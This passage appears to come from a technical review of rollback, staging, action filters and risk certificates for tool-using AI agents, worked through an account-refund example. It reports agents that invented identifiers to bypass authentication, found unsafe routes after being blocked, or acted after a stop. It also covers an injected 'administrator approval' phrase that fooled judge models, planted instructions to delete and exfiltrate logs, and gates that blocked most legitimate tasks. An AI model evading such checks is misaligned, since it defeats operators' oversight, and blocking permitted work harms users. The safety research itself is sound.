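The study also shows how easily a snapshot can miss something. In 15 trials, a scripted agent damaged a set of files, and Chen and colleagues checked whether work could continue after a rollback. With Cordon, which took a median of about 4 milliseconds to roll back, work could continue in all 15. With two standard commands in Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of code, it could continue in none, because those commands leave behind new files that Git isn't tracking. Adding a command that deletes those files raised the total to 12. The other three trials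 failed because Git had not restored the files' permissions.

### Sorting effects by whether they can wait

Cordon holds back every outward action, which causes trouble when the agent needs the result of one action for the next. For example, an agent can't email a hotel's confirmation number before it has made the booking. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by sorting effects into classes. For each tool, a developer writes a short adapter that states the class of the tool's effects and the resources they touch.

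| Class | Example | When the agent makes the call | On commit | On abort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversible, perhaps at a cost | Hotel reservation | It runs immediately | The reservation stands | Atomix cancels the reservation |
| Bufferable | Change to a local file | It waits | Atomix makes the change | Atomix discards the change |
| Irreversible | Email | It waits, and the agent receives a notice that the email is queued | Atomix sends the email | Atomix discards the email |

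When the agent finishes a unit of work, the coordinating software seals the transaction. Any later attempt to add to it aborts the whole transaction.

Atomix then checks for conflicts with other agents. It numbers the work in order and keeps a marker, called a frontier, for each resource, such as a customer's order. A frontier moves up to a given number only after every transaction with a lower number that touches the resource has finished. A transaction $T$ with number $e(T)$ may commit only if

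$$\text{frontier}(r) \ge e(T)$$

for every resource $r$ that it has read or changed. So if one agent is cancelling an order and a second is changing its delivery address, the second has to wait. If the cancellation goes through, the second agent's information is out of date, and Atomix aborts its transaction and tries again. Agents working on different orders don't hold each other up.

Atomix has no human approval step of its own, but it lets developers attach a final check between sealing and release, and a company could put its approval gate there. This is a good place for the gate because the agent can't add a 41st email to the batch after the employee has approved 40. But a slow answer delays later transactions on the same records. Atomix also doesn't detect changes that bypass it, such as an order a customer places on the website while the employee is deciding.

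Some final check is necessary before a transaction commits, because Atomix does not verify that the transaction makes sense. In a test with 22 invalid transactions, Atomix committed all 22 without a final check and none with one.

In the main test of staging, Mohammadi and colleagues ran a workflow 500 times with each method. Each time, the workflow prepared an email and then had a reason to abort, such as a failed tool or outdated data.

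| Method | Emails sent that should not have been |
| --- | --- |
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email wrongly labelled | 300 |

The saga did badly because it sends first and compensates later, and no later action can unsend an email. Restoring a checkpoint resets the workflow but not the recipient's inbox, so a second attempt can send the email again. In a matching set of runs that should have succeeded, every method delivered all 500 emails, so Atomix did not score zero by blocking everything. Two older techniques also scored zero once the researchers had set them up for email, and Atomix's main advantage over them was needing less code per tool.

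Atomix did no better than checkpoints at finishing tasks. On simulated customer-service tasks in which each tool call had a 30% chance of failing, agents with Atomix completed 57% cleanly and agents with checkpoints 53%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 30 tasks each. Agents with sagas completed 7%, and agents with no protection completed none. The fault rate is deliberately extreme, so these figures are more useful for ranking the methods than for predicting what results a company would get.

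Wrong labels, like the one on the email in the last row of the table, are a serious problem in practice because Atomix enforces whatever labels the developer supplies. Labels that are too broad only slow things down, but in a separate test of 200 runs, adapters that named too few of the affected resources led to 66 conflicting changes that Atomix failed to prevent.

### What other designs assume about the tools

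Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace such labels with a graded score. A human expert describes each tool in advance, and the system searches for a way to undo a proposed call before the agent makes it. An exact inverse scores $w$, the expert's confidence in the description. An inverse that works only under certain conditions scores the same if the conditions hold. A compensating action scores

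$$\phi = w \times (1 - w_{\text{loss}}),$$

where $w_{\text{loss}}$ reflects what the compensation fails to recover, such as a fee. Calls that use something up for good, or that have an effect outside the system, score zero. A sequence of steps gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks anything below 0.80.

With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, a refund would score 0.855 and go ahead. With a loss of 0.2 it would score 0.76, and POLAR would block it. An email would always score zero. Because POLAR uses the weakest step's score, 40 refunds score the same as one, although 40 are much harder to put right.

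POLAR improved the average task score in 8 of 18 combinations of six models and three kinds of customer-service work. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on airline tasks, but results on retail tasks were often worse, probably because the system blocked returns and exchanges that customers were entitled to. In one airline test, a version that could find no inverses, and so refused almost every change, gained 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full system. The benefit may therefore come from refusing many changes rather than from analysing reversibility. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that task scores don't directly measure prevented harm.

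STRATUS (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, lets the agent act and then checks the result. It is a team of agents that repair faults in cloud services, and it did at least 1.5 times as well as earlier agents on benchmark suites. As Kang and colleagues describe it, the agents work in limited batches, with a checkpoint for each. If a measure of the fault's severity shows that a batch has made things worse, an undo agent reverses the recorded actions. This suits cloud services because their health is constantly measured. It would do little for the account-closing job, where no alarm goes off when a customer receives too much money.

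*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the saga to groups of agents that plan together, for example to book a trip. The system pairs each operation with a compensating one and keeps a graph of which operations depend on which. When a step fails, it uses the graph to find which other operations it has to compensate for. Chang and Geng say that the job either completes or returns to the original state, which is too optimistic when cancelling a booking incurs a fee. According to Kang and colleagues, a language model writes the compensating actions, so these can be wrong too.

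*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes an agent that analyzes data in cycles of exploring, executing and validating. If a cycle fails validation, the system discards the cycle's files and its traces in the agent's memory, then tries again. With the same underlying model, the agent scored 74.6% on 104 analysis tasks, and Claude Code scored 64.0%. Discarding failed attempts seems to help a good deal, since the score on one group of tasks fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed steps could leave their results behind. But discarding a chart harms nobody, and the tests did not involve payments or messages.

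| Design | Response to a problem | What has to be true of the tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cordon | Discards staged effects | Every effect passes through Cordon and is visible to it |
| Atomix | Discards staged effects and compensates for the rest | The developer has labelled every tool correctly |
| POLAR | Blocks the call in advance | An expert has described correctly how to undo each call |
| STRATUS | Reverses changes that made things worse | Changes have a working undo, and measurements reveal the damage |
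| SagaLLM | Compensates in reverse order | Outside services accept the compensating actions |
| Agentic Transaction | Discards the attempt and retries | Effects stay in a workspace that the system controls |

### Applying the techniques to the 40 accounts

Emails are easy to hold back, because the company can just delete a draft from the outbox. It can hold back the refund requests too, but it has to send one to find out whether the payment provider will accept it. After that, it can only compensate. If customer 23 receives $315 instead of $31.50, the company has to ask for $283.50 back, and somebody who has ignored the account for years may well ignore the request.

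For the deletion, the agent can mark the 40 records as deleted, which hides them from ordinary use, and a scheduled program can erase them after 30 days. If customer 31 places an order in the meantime, an employee removes the mark. This works only if every program that reads the database handles the mark correctly. The marked data still exist, so a mark is not enough for a customer who has asked the company to erase their data.

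Holding back the emails can leave more customers with a refund and no explanation. Suppose the refunds run first and all 40 emails wait for a second approval. If somebody stops the agent after the 17th refund, 17 customers are in that position, whereas in the original job there was only one. It would be better for the employee to approve the refunds and emails together before either goes out. A simple program can then send each email as soon as the matching refund has gone through, and if the 23rd refund fails, the 23rd email stays in the outbox.

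| Effect | Before approval | After release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 refunds | Requests with exact amounts wait in the outbox | The company can pay a shortfall or ask for an excess back |
| 40 emails | Finished messages wait in the outbox | The company can only send a correction |
| 40 deletions | The records are untouched | An employee can remove the mark for 30 days |

This arrangement delays every refund until the employee answers. The program also has to compare each balance with the approved amount again immediately before it sends the refund.

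### Effects that resist undoing

Even a staged batch can fail partway through release. For example, the mail server might go down after sending 25 of 40 emails. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that software above the tools can't prevent this. Outside services would have to support releasing their effects together as a single indivisible step, and ordinary email servers and web services don't. Atomix can retry a limited number of times, then stop and record what has gone out.

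Other people may also see a change before anyone reverses it. Atomix runs reversible calls immediately, so outsiders can see their effects before commit. If an agent publishes a wrong price and the company corrects it ten minutes later, the database is back in its original state, but some customers may already have bought at the wrong price. Staging the change would have avoided this, but the agent would have had to wait.

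Compensation can also fail, and a failure becomes more likely as the number of effects grows. Suppose the company has to reverse all 40 refunds, and each reversal independently has a 95% chance of working. The chance that all 40 work is $0.95^{40}$, or about 13%, and the company should expect about two failures. The system must therefore record these failures accurately. When Mohammadi and colleagues made compensating actions fail 30% of the time, 43 of 600 transactions left some effects in place, and Atomix reported all 43. A version without this reporting labeled 36 transactions as clean when they were not.

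Undoing a change does not correct later work that builds on it. SagaLLM's dependency graph can identify later steps in the agents' own workflow, but it doesn't cover a figure that a colleague has copied into a spreadsheet. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, describes the same weakness in agents' memory. Systems that correct a stored fact rarely re-examine the summaries and decisions that drew on the old version.

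Restoring the agent itself also carries risks. Ding and colleagues cite research on attacks in which a restored agent repeats an earlier effect or regains a permission that should have lapsed. The payment system therefore needs its own record of completed refunds so it can reject duplicates from a restored agent.

### Rollback in 27 of 435 works

Research on such agents deals much more with storing and retrieving information than with undoing mistakes. Ding and colleagues found that 27 of the 435 works in their survey (about 6%) expose a rollback mechanism, while 269 deal with retrieval.

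Ding and colleagues started from 97 surveys and closely related works, followed citations two steps in each direction, and added the rest in fifteen rounds of searching. Many of those rounds targeted rollback, deletion and permissions, so a failure to look is unlikely to explain the low number. They labelled each work by the stages of an agent's information handling it covers, from observing to rolling back. A second person independently labelled 236 of the works. At least one of the two coders marked 19 of these as covering rollback, but both marked only 11, so they treat 27 as an estimate that could be off by several works.

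The 435 works also include benchmarks, other surveys and psychological research on how people forget, which wouldn't be expected to contain a rollback mechanism. The figure is therefore not a share of agent products, and the share among actual agent systems is probably higher than 6%. On the other hand, the 27 works include any that can restore an agent's stored information, compensate for a half-finished workflow, or undo an effect in the outside world. Ding and colleagues consider the last of these the most important and say it is rarer than the total suggests.

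They also state that none of the 27 reports how often recovery succeeds or what it costs. This seems slightly too strong, since they cite Cordon, which reports success and speed for its 15 rollback trials, though those trials involved only local files and scripted failures. Evidence from live use is even scarcer. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on reliability, found only one production study of agent applications, not counting agents that operate cloud services. A company will have to test its own rollback in a drill to know whether it works.

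## What can be proved about an agent behind a gate

A proof covers every run that satisfies its assumptions, while a rollback drill tests only the failures that the company thought of. Nobody can prove much about what a language model will propose, so researchers prove properties of the gate that hold whatever the model proposes. In this research a gate is usually a program that permits or blocks each tool call, with or without a person behind it.

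### Rules that a gate can enforce

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) asks which rules such a gate can enforce. The gate receives proposed actions one at a time, before they take effect, and has access to a record of the actions that have already gone through. It cannot undo an action. If everything the agent proposes obeys the rule, the gate may not block or change any of it.

Under these conditions, a gate can enforce a rule only if every violation can be identified at a specific step. A daily transfer cap meets this requirement. Suppose the cap is $100 per recipient per day, and the agent proposes transfers of $60, $30 and $20 to the same person. The first two bring the total to $90. The third would bring it to $110, so the gate blocks it.

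An agent that has paid but not confirmed hasn't yet broken the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation," however long it waits, because it could still confirm later. If the gate lets the payment through, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have confirmed.

In the account-closing job, "every refund is eventually followed by an email" has the same form. The company can replace it with a stricter rule that a gate can enforce, such as forbidding the agent to issue a new refund until the previous customer's email has gone out. If the agent then stops, at most one customer has a refund but no explanation. A deadline ("within ten minutes of the refund") would not work as well. The gate could detect a violation after ten minutes but not prevent it, because it can't stop time from passing or make the agent write the email.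 Ray's model omits this problem because it treats doing nothing as always safe.

Formally, let $A$ be the set of possible actions, including data such as the recipient and the amount, and let $A^\omega$ be the set of infinite sequences of actions. A policy $P \subseteq A^\omega$ is the set of acceptable sequences. It is a *safety property* if every unacceptable sequence $x$ has a beginning that no continuation $y$ can rescue:

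$$\forall x \notin P \;\; \exists n \;\; \forall y: \quad x_{\le n}\, y \notin P,$$

where $x_{\le n}$ is the first $n$ actions of $x$. Such a beginning is a bad prefix, and all other finite sequences are good prefixes. A gate is sound if the actions it lets through never form a bad prefix, and transparent if it never alters a sequence in $P$. Ray proves that, for any nonempty $P$, a gate can be both if and only if $P$ is a safety property and the gate's machinery can recognise the good prefixes. The machinery consists of a finite set of internal states, some stored data, and counters such as one running total per recipient per day.

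If $P$ is a safety property, a gate can enforce it by tracking the actions so far and blocking any action that would complete a bad prefix. For the other half of the proof, suppose $P$ is not a safety property. Then some unacceptable sequence $x$ has no bad prefix, so every beginning of $x$ can still be extended to an acceptable sequence. Let an agent propose the actions of $x$ one by one. At each step, the actions so far also begin some acceptable sequence, which a transparent gate must leave unchanged, so the gate allows the next action. It therefore allows all of $x$ and is not sound.

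The limit exists because some actions cannot be undone. Ray compares the gate with an older theoretical monitor, the edit automaton, which can hold actions back and release them later. It enforces the payment rule by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives. Staging gives a company some of this ability because the harness can hold a refund and its email until both are ready, but the release can still fail partway.

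A gate can't enforce any more rules by acting at random or substituting a different action. Ray also considers handing blocked actions to a person, but only one who always returns a safe action. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, so the theorem offers little support for a gate that relies on an employee's judgement.

If a rule language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, no program can determine for every policy whether it would ever block anything. Such a program is possible if the counters only go up, as running totals for caps and quotas do. A company that wants to check its policy before the job starts therefore has a good reason to use only counters that go up.

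### Filters with machine-checked rules

An action filter is a program that permits or blocks tool calls by fixed rules. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) prove the most basic guarantee for such a filter: if a deterministic program outside the model decides on every action, and no action can bypass it, then nothing the model writes can cause a denied action to run. This is close to true by definition. They call it authorisation security and distinguish it from overall safety, since an agent permitted to send emails can still send a harmful one.

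The program might also implement its rules wrongly. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, rule this out by writing the filter in Lean 4, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. Their filter permits a call only if some rule authorises it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies and no check fails for lack of data. Rules can refer to past events, such as the agent having read a particular order. They prove that the running program's decisions match the formal meaning of the policy for every possible history.

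For the account-closing job, the company could have the filter block any refund that doesn't equal the customer's balance in the database. Unlike auto mode's classifier, the filter would look up the balance itself, so it would block a refund of $315 to customer 23, whose balance is $31.50. But if the database holds the wrong balance, the filter will permit a refund that matches it. The guarantee also assumes that every consequential call passes through the filter.

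Sankar and colleagues tested five small and medium-sized models on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. Without the filter, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids, and with it they carried out none. Task success was 72.7% without the filter and 70.9% with it when the agent received an explanation of each refusal, a difference that could be due to chance.

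A language model acting as judge still found breaches of the original written policy in 6.5% of the filtered runs, compared with 9.7% of the unfiltered ones. Some of these were the judge's mistakes, but others were breaches of requirements that nobody had translated into formal rules, and a proof can't detect a missing rule. A proof also doesn't ensure that a filter is useful. On a second benchmark, the filter cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut the completion rate of legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the researchers had given the agents no permission to change anything.

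Exact rules are harder to write for agents that run arbitrary commands, since the text of a command may not show what it does. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records what it actually reads, writes and sends, and then either commits the changes or discards them. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and runs the identical upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because it has transferred the "sensitive" label from the inventory to the report. The paper proves in Lean that the policy satisfies invariants such as "no sensitive file is uploaded". The proofs depend on how Tether interprets the recorded activity. Its interpretation is cautious. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data flowed between them.

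On two sets of realistic coding tasks, Tether stopped every attack within its scope and wrongly stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs, respectively. Database queries and background programs were out of scope, and Tether can only block all access to them. This makes it a poor fit for the account-closing job, which consists mostly of calls to a database and a payment provider.

According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), enforcement can be proved only if the policy is written in a language with precise meaning and, usually, the possible actions form a well-defined list. Agents that combine tools freely and visit arbitrary web addresses have no such list. The account-closing agent is easier because it only needs to read, export, refund, email and delete, but the company's written policy still has to be turned into rules. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a compiler that produces gates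 from written policies and verifies the gates before the agent runs. Having a language model check every call instead lengthened the simulations by 74% on average.

### Judges that make mistakes

Some rules depend on facts that no program can look up. Ray's example is a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients. Somebody or something has to judge whether a message contains personal information, and that judgment will sometimes be wrong.

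Let $m$ be the gate's miss rate, the probability that it lets a violation through, and let $\text{roc}(m)$ be the lowest probability of blocking an acceptable action that any gate with the same information can achieve at that miss rate. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, shows that the best gate blocks an action when the evidence is sufficiently more likely for a violation than for an acceptable action. Combining several judges or wrapping them in more software can't beat $\text{roc}(m)$ if they all use the same information. More information can lower $\text{roc}(m)$, so showing the judge the customer's balance may help more than adding a second judge.

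Small miss rates add up over a long interval. If each of $H$ actions is a violation with probability $q$, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one violation gets through is

$$1 - (1 - qm)^H.$$

If an agent proposes 40 refunds per job and one in 200 is wrong on average, a gate that misses 10% of wrong refunds lets at least one wrong refund through in about 2% of jobs. If an attacker controls the agent and every proposal is a violation, at least one gets through in 98.5% of jobs.

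Ray also shows how to set the gate's threshold from examples so that the chance of an unsafe run stays below a chosen limit $\delta$. The method holds the miss rate for each action at $\delta/H$ and requires future violations to resemble the known ones. With $n$ known violations, the smallest miss rate it can certify without blocking everything is $1/(n+1)$. A limit of 5% over 40 refunds means 0.125% per refund, which requires at least 799 examples of wrong refunds, and few companies would have that many. Calibrating on whole past jobs avoids the division by 40 but requires future jobs to resemble past ones.

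The same shortage appeared in Ray's experiments, which used 97 ordinary instructions and 35 harmful ones. At a target miss rate of 5%, the method made all 23 judges block everything. At 10%, one mid-sized model missed about 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the ordinary ones. The judges received only short instructions without context, so these figures may be too pessimistic for real tool calls.

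An attacker can raise the judges' miss rate without changing the action. When Ray added a short phrase about an administrator's prior approval to the text the judges read, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. The calibration was based on the assumption that nobody would add such a phrase.

### When blocking changes what the agent does next

These calculations treat the agent's proposals as fixed, but an agent usually tries something else after a refusal. Ray uses two imaginary agents to show why this matters. Each agent's first proposal breaks the rules half the time, and the judge can't tell good proposals from bad ones. If the gate allows the first proposal, both agents behave well afterwards. If the gate blocks it, the first agent stops, while the second makes another proposal that is just as likely to break the rules.

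A gate that must never let a violation through has to block every proposal it can't distinguish from a violation. On average, it blocks 0.5 harmless proposals per run with the first agent and 1 with the second, even though the two agents behave identically without a gate and the judge scores them identically. No number of logs from ungated runs can show which agent is which, so a company that tests its judge only on such logs doesn't know how the gated agent will perform.

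Ray then ran a real agent 949 times under each of three conditions, with attackers' instructions hidden in some of the material:

| Condition | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No gate | None | 45 | 25.4% |
| Gate with a small judge | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |
| Gate with a larger judge | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |

The small judge looks much safer mainly because it blocked most of what the agent tried to do. In a second comparison, on 389 matched tasks, 29 attacks succeeded only without the larger judge's gate and 22 succeeded only with it. Ray takes the 22 as proof that blocking an agent can lead it to take new unsafe actions. Ordinary variation between runs might account for some of them, but other work has found the same behaviour. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes models that invented user identifiers to get past authentication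 checks and found other unsafe routes after a direct violation failed.

Many agents get stuck when a gate blocks them. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), safety checks intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94% of runs, and the agents often ran out of turns before finding an acceptable alternative. When Sankar and colleagues told agents which rule a call had broken, the share of denied actions that agents later carried out properly rose slightly, from 5.5% to 9.1%. But *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that a gate raised task success on one benchmark by stopping agents from silently corrupting data in ways they couldn't repair later.

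### A risk bound computed from logs

A gate that checks one action at a time doesn't by itself limit the risk of a whole job. Ali Baheri and Peng Wei compute a limit on that risk from ordinary logs in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*. The limit holds for any model that acts through the same filter, so a company could replace the model without redoing the calculation.

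They describe the agent's situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the agent has write access". Each combination of answers is a state $s$. The rest of the notation is as follows:

- $S_u$ is the set of unsafe states, in which irreversible harm has occurred. It is absorbing, which means the system never leaves it.
- HALT is an action that hands control to a person. It leads to $\bot$, a final state that is safe by assumption.
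- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $D(s)$ is the set of actions that the filter permits in state $s$. It always includes HALT.
- $V_k(s)$ is the highest probability, over all possible models behind the filter, of reaching $S_u$ from $s$ within $k$ steps.

By definition, $V_k$ is 1 in unsafe states and 0 in $\bot$. With no steps left, $V_0$ is 0 in all other states too. For these other states, the recursion is

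$$V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{k-1}(s').$$

The maximum stands for the worst model, which always picks the permitted action most likely to end in harm.

In practice nobody knows $P$. The logs give only an estimate $\hat p(s')$, the share of past cases in which action $a$ in state $s$ led to $s'$. Baheri and Wei therefore consider every distribution $q$ close to the estimate. Their confidence set $C_{s,a}$ contains each $q$ that satisfies

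$$\sum_{s'} |q(s') - \hat p(s')| \le \rho, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n} \ln \frac{(2^j - 2)R}{\delta}},$$

and that gives no probability to outcomes the engineers have ruled out. Here $n$ is the number of logged cases used for this state and action, $j$ is the number of possible next states, $R$ is the number of state-action pairs with an uncertain outcome, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that any of the sets misses the truth. The cautious version of the recursion uses the worst member of each set:

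$$\bar V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)} \; \max_{q \in C_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} q(s')\, \bar V_{k-1}(s').$$

In an invented example of one step, the refund agent holds a current balance, holds an outdated balance, or is in the unsafe state, where a wrong refund has gone out. In the logs, 1% of refunds issued with a current balance were wrong, and 4% left the agent with an outdated balance for the next customer. Of the refunds issued with an outdated balance, 20% were wrong. With $\delta = 0.05$, $j = 3$ and $R = 2$, about 3,045 logged refunds from each of the first two states give $\rho = 0.06$.

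The worst distribution moves half of $\rho$, or 0.03, from the least dangerous outcome to the most dangerous one. With one step left, the risk is therefore $0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04$ if the balance is current and $0.20 + 0.03 = 0.23$ if it is outdated. With two steps left, starting from a current balance, the calculation is:

| Next state | Share in logs | Worst case | Risk with one step left | Product |
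| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balance current | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.0368 |
| Balance outdated | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.0092 |
| Wrong refund sent | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.0400 |

The products add up to 0.086, so the certified risk is 8.6%. Treating the logged shares as exact would have given 2.75%. If the filter allowed only HALT when the balance is outdated, the certified risk would fall to 7.8%. The gain is small because most of the 8.6% comes from uncertainty about refunds with a current balance, which only more logs can reduce.

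The theorem gives an upper bound, $\bar V_T(s_0)$, on the probability that a model behind the filter reaches an unsafe state within $T$ steps of the starting state $s_0$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the logs, the bound holds for all such models at once. If it exceeds the company's risk budget, an algorithm removes permitted actions one at a time until it fits. The company has to fix $n$ before looking at the logs and use exactly the first $n$ cases of each state-action pair, because the agent's earlier results influenced what it did later. If a pair has fewer than $n$ cases, its confidence set contains every distribution over the possible outcomes, so an action that never appears in the logs counts as if its worst possible outcome were certain.

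### How the certificate performed

Baheri and Wei first used a grid of 49 squares in which they knew the true probabilities. An agent had to cross it without slipping into an unsafe block in the middle, and the risk budget was 10%. They drew 100 independent sets of logs with 2,500 runs each and another 100 with 12,000 runs each, and built a new filter from each set. The true worst-case risk stayed below both the certificate and the budget for all 200 filters. The certificates were very cautious, averaging 7.4% with 12,000 runs, while the true risk averaged 0.8%.

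The second environment was a simulated file system in which an agent had to make an authorised change. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a competent scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A plug-in method, which treats the logged frequencies as exact, gave the unseen hazards a probability of zero, so it certified zero risk and forbade nothing. An adversarial controller then caused harm in all 200 repetitions. Baheri and Wei's filter forbade 4.2% of the state-action pairs, and the same adversary never succeeded. A simple rule that forbade every pair seen fewer than ten times was also safe, but it ruled out 80.2% of them.

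They then put seven controllers behind one filter for 150 runs each. Hidden instructions in 39 of each 150 runs told the agent to delete the production logs and email them out. They report these results for five of the seven (Qwen2.5 is a family of open models, and the size is the number of parameters):

| Controller | Unsafe without filter | Unsafe with filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
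| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, more random output | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

None of the 1,050 runs ended in an unsafe state. The 3-billion-parameter model did better with the filter because the filter blocked it from changing permissions before requesting confirmation. Once blocked, the model requested confirmation. The smallest model made the same mistake every time and never recovered.

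The certified risk in this environment was already 0.00, since the filter blocked every route to harm that the engineers had described. The zero from the runs is therefore evidence that the software works as designed, but the runs can't reveal a hazard missing from the description, because neither the filter nor the definition of "unsafe" would include it.

The bound also requires the yes-or-no facts to capture everything in the past that affects what happens next. Suppose the payment provider starts holding refunds for review after the 20th in an hour. The outcome of the 21st then depends on a count the states don't record. Baheri and Wei offer a statistical test for such gaps. It found none in the full file-system model and detected one when they deleted the fact about confirmation. But passing the test does not prove the facts are sufficient.

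They also calculate that if the hidden past can shift the outcome probabilities by up to $\eta$, on the same scale as $\rho$, the bound grows by up to $T\eta/2$. For the 81 effects between the two approvals, a shift of 0.01 could add about 40 percentage points to the bound. The certificate suits short tasks with few relevant facts much better than long intervals.

### Half-finished refunds and the HALT action

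The most important assumption for an agent between approvals is that HALT leads to safety from every state that isn't already unsafe. This was reasonable in the simulated file system, but it is false in the account-closing job, at least if the states record only whether a wrong refund has gone out.

In the earlier case, the agent halts after the 17th refund and its sub-agent repeats that refund ten minutes later. No wrong refund has gone out at the moment of the halt, so the recursion gives HALT a risk of zero. The repeated refund then causes harm after the system has reached a state that was supposed to be final and safe, so the certified bound was wrong. More logs of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because each logged run ends at HALT and doesn't include what follows.

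*Stop Means Stop* documents the same problem in real frameworks. Some calls took effect during an approval pause, or after the framework had reported a cancellation or a timeout. Some effects also happened twice when a paused run resumed.

To repair the certificate, the company has to make pending effects part of the state. It could add facts such as "a refund has gone out and its email hasn't", "another agent holds a live key" and "a job is scheduled". Let $h(s)$ be the probability that halting in state $s$ leads to unacceptable harm. HALT then contributes $h(s)$ instead of zero:

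$$V_k(s) = \max\left\{ h(s),\; \max_{a \in D(s),\, a \neq \text{HALT}} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{k-1}(s') \right\}.$$

If $h$ is 10% in the state right after a refund, and the agent is almost certain to pass through that state, the risk of the whole job is at least about 10%, because the worst model halts there. The filter can't forbid HALT, so with a risk budget of 5% it would have to forbid the refunds. In the original theory some filter always meets the budget, since an agent that may only halt has zero risk. Once halting can do harm, there may be no such filter, and then the company has to change what a halt does, for example by having the harness disable the keys and cancel the scheduled job.

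Software can keep the necessary record. Sankar and colleagues' filter writes a reservation before each permitted call runs. If the outcome is unknown, the reservation stays, and the filter refuses a second attempt at an operation that may happen only once. Customer 17 would not receive the money twice, even if the agent crashed halfway. The external gate in *Stop Means Stop* also removes duplicates and blocks late effects after a stop. The paper verifies a model of the gate's core with several proof tools and reports no difference between the model and the running code in 12 million operations. All of this depends on every effect passing through the gate.

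The gate in *Stop Means Stop* does not guarantee that anyone will ever decide on a held effect, and by Ray's theorem it cannot. Any violation of "no effect runs after a stop" occurs at a definite step, but "every held effect eventually gets a decision" has the same form as the rule about payments and confirmations.

### What a certifier needs to know

In Baheri and Wei's theory, HALT is safe everywhere, so the filter always has at least one safe response even if it knows little about the situation. Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, work out what happens without this guarantee. Let $y$ be what the harness observes, $a$ the agent's proposal, and $C$ the set of states in which the system should remain. Let $C_{y,a}$ contain all the states in $C$ that fit both the observation and the proposal, and let $S_C(x, a)$ be the responses that are certain to keep the system in $C$ if the true state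 is $x$. A harness that decides from the current observation and proposal alone can keep the system in $C$ exactly when each combination of the two that can occur has some response $u$ with

$$u \in S_C(x, a) \quad \text{for all } x \in C_{y,a}.$$

In words, there must be one response that is safe in all the situations the harness cannot tell apart.

Suppose the connection drops during the 17th refund and the agent proposes to try again. The refund may or may not have gone through.

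| What really happened | Safe responses |
| --- | --- |
| The refund went through | Send the email, or wait |
| The refund failed | Try again, or wait |

Waiting is the only response on both lists. If waiting is also harmful, perhaps because the account stays locked, no response is safe. Giving the agent a way to ask the payment provider what happened would change this, but a better model would not.

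The agent's history can matter as much as the state of the outside world. Suppose an agent that has read the current customer's balance always proposes the right refund, while one that hasn't may guess. A certifier that ignores what the agent has read must assume that the agent might guess at any time. Zhong and Zhu prove that this simplification can destroy a certificate even though it leaves out no possible proposal. In their extreme example, every state is certifiable with the history and none is without it. They also prove a converse, that the proposal can reveal which situation the agent is in and make a safe response possible again, because the harness receives the proposal before it responds.

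A system can stay safe by waiting forever, but then it never finishes its task. Zhong and Zhu therefore separate two guarantees. The first is that the harness can keep the system safe indefinitely. The second is that it can also reach a verified finish within a fixed number of steps, whatever happens, as long as the assumptions hold. The second guarantee implies the first, but not vice versa.

They illustrated the difference with 1,800 runs in which models proposed updates to a service that had two backends, only one of which was valid at any moment. An update could fail silently, with the same acknowledgement as a success. In each of four set-ups, 428 of the 450 runs had proposals that stayed within the rules, and their outcomes were:

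| Set-up | Runs completed | Completion verified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full information and control | 428 | 428 |
| Harness doesn't know which backend is valid | 0 | 0 |
| Harness knows, but can use only one backend | 410 | 410 |
| Harness can't check whether an update took effect | 410 | Impossible |

None of these runs broke a safety rule. The second row shows zero because the researchers programmed the harness to wait in uncertain cases. The last row is closer to everyday practice. Nearly all the runs finished, but the harness could not identify which ones.

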